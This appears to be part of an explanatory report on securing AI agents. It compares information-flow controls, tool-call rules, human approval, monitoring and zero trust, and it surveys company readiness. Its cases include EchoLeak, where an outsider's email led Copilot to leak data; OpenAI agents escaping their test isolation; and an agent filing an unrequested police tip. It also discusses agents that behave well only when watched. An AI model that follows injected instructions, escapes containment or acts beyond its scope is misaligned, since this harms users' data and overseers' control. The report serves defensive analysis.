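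Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces an assistant's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. However, Shi and colleagues list reduced usefulness as a drawback, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this type reduce usefulness by up to 30%. The description "comparable" therefore seems to understate the loss.

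Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind FIDES, also argue that the usual comparison of defended and undefended agents is unfair. It counts a task as failed if the system blocks one of the defended agent's steps, even though in practice the agent could ask a person, and it gives the undefended agent credit for steps that a careful company would have made it ask about. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most k requests for human approval, as well as the total number of requests.

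By these measures, even basic information-flow control cut the number of approval requests on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, takes the security rules into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available. On WASP, a benchmark whose tasks never require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads, Prudentia needed no approvals. These tests contained no attacks and assumed the person would always approve, so they measure how often the agent interrupts someone, not whether the interruptions do any good.

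GPT-4o is now an old model. Newer models resist injection better and are probably better at working with hidden data. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. The figures in the table may therefore overstate both the danger without a defence and the number of tasks that a defence prevents the assistant from completing.

### When a person has to approve

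All these systems send some decisions to a person. Surapani and colleagues would require a person's approval only for actions with serious consequences: messages to outsiders, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases. Low-risk reading would go ahead with a log entry. The system that holds the data would automatically check actions in between.

They also think that a bare "Allow this action?" is nearly useless, because the person can't tell what authority they are granting. For the price file, Okafor would need to see the file's name and sensitivity, the recipient, the task she originally set and the fact that a supplier's email prompted the request. She should be able to approve it once, change the details or refuse. The email's role is probably the most useful of these facts, but a system can show it only if it has tracked where the data came from.

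Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of clicking through frequent requests "approval fatigue". The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a test with dangerous commands, according to the blog Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A clerk who approves 300 payments a day would reach 50 by mid-morning.

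Anthropic used such evidence to justify letting the classifier replace most manual approvals, which also makes its product more convenient. The test involved coding commands, and an accountant might be more careful with payments. Still, the gap is large enough that a company shouldn't rely on a tired reviewer to catch what its other controls miss. Progent's attack rate fell to zero when a person reviewed every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness.

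Asking users for approval less often, with larger requests, may work better. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read requests when the content is worth reading. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend grouping related actions into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold.

Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. That answer matters much more, because the system then treats everything in the email as trusted. Okafor would have to read the whole email before agreeing, including any part she hadn't expected.

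### An agent with bad aims

Like a payment cap, rules on tool calls limit a misaligned agent too, because they apply regardless of its motives. Surapani and colleagues add that a system that can withdraw an agent's permissions in the middle of a job enforces a kind of corrigibility, or acceptance of correction, even if the agent is unwilling.

The protection depends on every action passing through the check and on the rules coming from somewhere other than the agent. An agent with a general-purpose command line can do many things that a rule about payments doesn't cover. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write its rules, which is reasonable against an outside attacker but less so if the model itself is the threat.

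Information-flow control protects less against a misaligned agent than against strangers. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planning model is trustworthy. If a misaligned agent has read nothing from outside, all its data is trusted, so its decisions pass the trusted-action rule. Okafor could release the price file because an outgoing message needed to pass only one of the two rules, and the same arrangement would let the agent release it. Requiring both rules would stop the agent, but Okafor would then have to add the supplier to the reader list before the assistant could send the file.

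Surapani and colleagues observe that authorization research generally assumes the agent complies with its controls, while safety researchers study agents that might reason about those controls and behave well only when watched. They want tests that combine the two approaches. In all the benchmarks described here, the attacker is someone other than the agent.

### Harm inside the task

None of these controls can stop a harmful act that the task itself permits. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope. Their example is an attacker who persuades an agent to favour one product among several valid options. Their tests omit two AgentDojo attacks of this type, in which the agent books a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a human customer just as easily.

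The same limit applies to an agent that scores suppliers. It has permission to read the bids and write a number from 1 to 10, so a biased score breaks no access rule. Labels can show that a score depends on text the suppliers wrote, but this is true of every score, so the labels can't be used to tell which ones are biased.

Labels work somewhat better for supplier 4471's new bank account. A company can require the account number in a payment to come from a trusted source, and a number that arrived by email would not qualify. The system would then refuse the payment, no matter who sent the email, until someone phoned the supplier.

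## How do the three defences compare on the same cases?

Few companies can build all three defences at once, so it helps to know which would have mattered in past incidents. The verdicts below are judgements based on the public record, and they assume that whoever ran the affected system already had a competent version of the defence in place. Agent-specific access controls include delegated authority, data labels and rules on tool calls.

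| Case | Insider-threat monitoring | Zero-trust architecture | Agent-specific access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: in a demonstration, an outsider's email made Copilot leak data | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, because the data went to an approved address | Data labels would probably have prevented it; limits on permissions would not |
| Meta's recovery tool: hackers got reset links for other people's accounts | Probably detected it weeks earlier | Limited it to accounts without two-factor authentication | Probably prevented it |
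| Drift: a thief copied customer data with stolen tokens | Probably detected it and limited the loss | Probably prevented it with a device check | Probably prevented it with tokens bound to Drift |
| Cline: a thief released an altered version of a coding agent | Probably detected it, but after some people had installed it | Probably prevented it with segmentation | Probably prevented it with least privilege |
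| Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents left their test unprompted | Detected it late; an earlier response would have limited it | Limited it | Limited it slightly |

### The less obvious verdicts

In EchoLeak, the data left through the program that displayed Copilot's answer, so rules on tool calls would not have blocked it. Delegation wouldn't have helped either, because Copilot was using permissions the employee had. Data labels could have stopped the leak, since the answer combined an outsider's email with confidential files, but only if Microsoft had treated displaying an answer as a way of sending data. A programmer could easily miss that, because the employee was entitled to see everything on the screen.

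Monitoring could have caught the fault in the Meta case quickly, even though each reset looked like the assistant's normal work. Hackers took over roughly 20,000 accounts in 44 days, or more than 450 a day. No reset link should have gone to an address that didn't match the account, so a daily count of such links would have exposed the fault almost at once. But someone would have had to think of counting them, and tracking only the total number of resets might not have revealed anything.

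Agent-specific controls would have made Meta's tool confirm that the person asking had a right to the account. Meta believed it already had such a check, so this conclusion applies only to a control that someone has tested.

For Drift, zero trust and agent-specific controls get the same verdict because both can reject a token used from the wrong machine. If the thief had worked from Drift's own servers, the token would have passed both checks, and monitoring would have been the main safeguard left.

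How the defences fare in the Cline case depends on how the thief got the publishing token. If it came from the agent that sorted bug reports, either segmentation or least privilege would have kept it out of reach. Neither would have helped if the thief found it some other way, though dropping long-lived tokens, as the maintainers later did, would probably still have blocked the release.

OpenAI had isolated its agents. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), they got out partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. No access policy can allow for a specific flaw that nobody has found, but stricter segmentation could have kept the agents away from other internal systems. Rules on tool calls would have been weak because the agents needed a lot of freedom for their task, which was to attack software. Tight rules would restrain an ordinary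 procurement agent better because its job is narrower.

In three of the five cases, the customers at risk didn't control the system that failed. A company that used Drift could monitor its own Salesforce logs and limit what Drift was allowed to read, but it couldn't change how Salesloft stored tokens. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, finds the same problem when agents from different organizations deal with one another. Any one organization can apply fewer controls alone when there is less shared authority over the agents.

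### When each defence acts and what it needs to know

Access controls can block a payment before it goes out, while most monitoring starts afterwards. Monitoring partly makes up for this because it can catch harm nobody thought to forbid. For example, Anthropic's rules for its web-browsing model didn't rule out filling in forms, but a person reading the log would probably have questioned a homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

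A company that monitors an agent needs to know what the agent's normal work looks like and which actions were the agent's own. Zero trust requires a list of the company's agents, devices, systems and approved destinations. Agent-specific controls require the most knowledge, because someone has to specify what each task needs, who authorized it and which data to trust.

Companies often don't have that knowledge when they start using an agent. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named defining what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing intruders, told Zorz that companies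 plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

### What the defences cost

Monitoring takes little work to set up, since most companies already keep logs, but running it takes a lot of staff time because people have to check all the false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents' logs are large and often repetitive, which makes the useful entries hard to find.

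With agent-specific controls, more of the work comes at the beginning. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) asked respondents how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain credentials for a typical agent. Three days or less was the answer from 40%, while 20% said four to ten days, 7% said longer, and about a third didn't know. At four days each, 100 agents would need 400 working days, nearly two years of one engineer's time. Baron suggests this effort may explain why companies fall back on shared accounts.

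These controls can also make an agent less useful, as the drop in completed tasks with FIDES showed. Zero trust reduces usefulness less while its policy engine is running, but an outage can stop every payment in the company. Automatic checks take a fraction of a second, but a payment that needs human approval on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

Monitoring reduces employees' privacy. The Five Eyes guidance recommends watching users' prompts as well as the agent's tool calls, memory and reasoning. If Maria Okafor asks an assistant to explain the sick-leave policy or draft a complaint about her manager, her request is logged and a reviewer may read it. Zero trust collects information that is less intimate, mostly about devices, locations and working hours. Delegation requires names and permissions but seldom the content of a conversation.

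A company can make monitoring less intrusive by having software scan the logs first and by limiting which staff may open them, though an investigator will sometimes need to read the whole conversation.

### How they fail

When monitoring fails, no alert appears, so the company may not find out for months. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey in which seven of 202 organizations said they usually first heard about an agent's out-of-scope behavior from a customer or partner.

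Zero trust fails when a properly identified agent makes a permitted request for a bad reason. Agent-specific controls can fail the same way, but they are also likely to weaken over time, because people have a reason to widen a rule when it blocks legitimate work and rarely have a reason to narrow it again. After a year of exceptions, the procurement agent's originally narrow permissions could be as broad as those of the shared service account they replaced.

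### Each defence needs the others

Monitoring depends on agents having their own identities. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 53% of organizations said they log agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, points out that investigators then have to work out which actions were the agent's before they can tell what it affected. Two in five organizations said they can't reconstruct what an agent did.

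An alarm is also of little use if nobody can cut off the agent quickly. Riley reports that organizations take an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials and keys. An agent that makes ten requests a second could make 2.16 million in that time, but only 6,000 with a token that expires after ten minutes. Short-lived tokens can therefore partly make up for slow monitoring.

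Zero trust depends on an inventory of agents, because a policy engine can't apply sensible rules to an agent that nobody has registered. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) warns that unapproved and abandoned agents create blind spots, though Microsoft sells both agents and the software for managing them.

A limited grant, in turn, depends on zero trust's gateways, because a hijacked agent can avoid the check on its grant if the accounting system accepts requests by another route. Monitoring can help keep grants small, because the logs show which permissions an agent hasn't used for three months.

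All three defences rely on an inventory and separate identities, so a company with little money should probably start there.

### How many companies have the basics

The best available figures come from surveys, and security companies paid for nearly all of them. Mascellino's figures are from a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran for Cequence Security. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed companies for Strata Identity. It also ran a survey for Aembit, which is Baron's report, and one for Token Security, which it announced in April (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, ran its own poll.

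| Finding | Share | Respondents and date | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack a reliable inventory of agents | 47% | 202, reported September 2026 | Cequence |
| Keep a real-time registry of agents | 21% | 285, September–October 2025 | Strata |
| Found unknown agents in the past year | 82% | 418, January 2026 | Token |
| Enforce a unique identity for every agent | 54.5% | 202, reported September 2026 | Cequence |
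| Give agents a dedicated identity | 36% | 228, January 2026 | Aembit |
| Can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes | 32.2% | 202, reported September 2026 | Cequence |
| Are very confident they could quickly revoke an agent's access | 29% | 228, January 2026 | Aembit |
| Have a documented, regularly tested way to shut down AI systems | 12% | Over 3,400, reported March 2026 | ISACA |

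The 12% figure comes from *The AI security gap* by ISACA, which sells AI courses and credentials. The poll covered AI systems in general, not only agents. In the same poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour (ISACA, 2026).

Cequence, Strata, Token and Aembit sell products that address the gaps their surveys found, so they benefit when the gaps look large. Respondents have a reason to make the gaps look small, since they are describing their own work. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. In Token's survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, although 82% had recently discovered agents they hadn't known about.

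The two identity figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Cequence's survey asked about enforcing a rule for all agents. Aembit's asked how agents are typically identified and allowed several answers, and 43% of respondents chose shared service accounts. With samples this small, either figure could be off by six or seven percentage points by chance alone, and by more if the respondents were not typical.

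Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, also advises caution about sponsored surveys that use different methods. As rough estimates, though, the figures suggest that at most about half of organizations have a reliable inventory, between a third and just over half give agents their own identities, and about a third could stop an agent quickly.

An inventory of agents is harder to keep than a list of staff. Jai Dargan, whose company Hydden works on identity management, told Stojan that existing identity tools track personnel events such as hiring. An agent that exists for one minute won't appear in a quarterly review.

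### Low-risk work only

Because these defences are immature, the Five Eyes agencies advise restraint. In guidance that the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April and CISA on 1 May, they tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

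Reversibility might mean that the procurement agent's payments wait until the next morning before the bank sends them, or that files it deletes stay in a recovery folder for 30 days. These delays give a slow monitor time to catch a problem. They also apply whether an attacker, a misaligned agent or a wrong account number caused it.

Reversibility helps much less with leaks. Meta could lock the stolen accounts and return them to their owners, but it couldn't take back private messages that the hackers had already read. The direct harm in the Drift theft was disclosure, as it would have been in a real EchoLeak attack. Containment matters more for that kind of harm, and its surest form is keeping confidential data away from agents that don't need it.

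The agencies recommend restricting agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend that a human and several agents approve any high-stakes action, which an agent limited to low-risk work would never take. In its July notice, the Australian agency partly resolves this tension by telling organizations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and access.

Many companies already let AI change their systems or act without human approval. In the Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners, 99% said they use agents in software development, and 73% let agents change code, release settings or live systems. In the survey Zorz describes, 70% let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI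 can act on its own. These figures depend heavily on who answers, and 18% of Baron's respondents said in January that they used no agents at all.

But companies were already addressing the agencies' concerns. In Token's survey, taken before the guidance appeared, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, and only 13% described their agents as fully autonomous. Enforcement was weaker. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required human approval and 24% required a log entry, but only 11% blocked the action automatically.

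### Old access problems or a new threat

Some consultants and security companies argue that agents mostly inherit problems that companies already had. Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren't creating security problems* describes managers who copy permissions from one employee to the next, and staff who keep their old access when they change roles. An employee might have had access to a salary file for years without knowing it existed. An assistant can find that file in seconds and quote it in a summary. TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*, an opinion piece by Ed Williams of the security company LevelBlue, takes a similar view.

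Others describe agents as a new kind of insider. Borah (2026), in *Shadow AI Agents*, warns that employees now start agents that inherit their access and act at machine speed, often where the security team can't see them. Itamar Apelblat, the head of Token Security, calls agents "a new type of identity" and says older controls don't work on them.

Each side has a commercial interest in its position. A consultancy can charge for cleaning up permissions, and an established security company benefits if its existing services still suffice. Borah works for Akto, which sells security software for agents, and Token would lose much of its market if companies could manage agents with the tools they already own. The Five Eyes agencies sell nothing and take a position between the two. They want companies to handle agents within existing security programmes, but warn that current lists of threats may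 miss attacks unique to agents.

The cases mostly support the view that these are old security problems. The failures at Meta, Salesloft and Cline involved a missing identity check and stolen tokens, and security staff knew how to prevent both long before language models existed. EchoLeak is different because an email could redirect a program that was working as designed. The Hugging Face intrusion is the hardest to call an old problem, since no outsider was involved and the agents found their own way out.

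The two views also differ on how much the model matters. Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one under tight restrictions. That is a good reason to fix permissions first. But whether restrictions hold depends partly on the model, because a weaker one might never have found the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape theirs. A company that upgrades the model behind its procurement agent should therefore retest whether the agent's restrictions hold, even if its permissions haven't changed.
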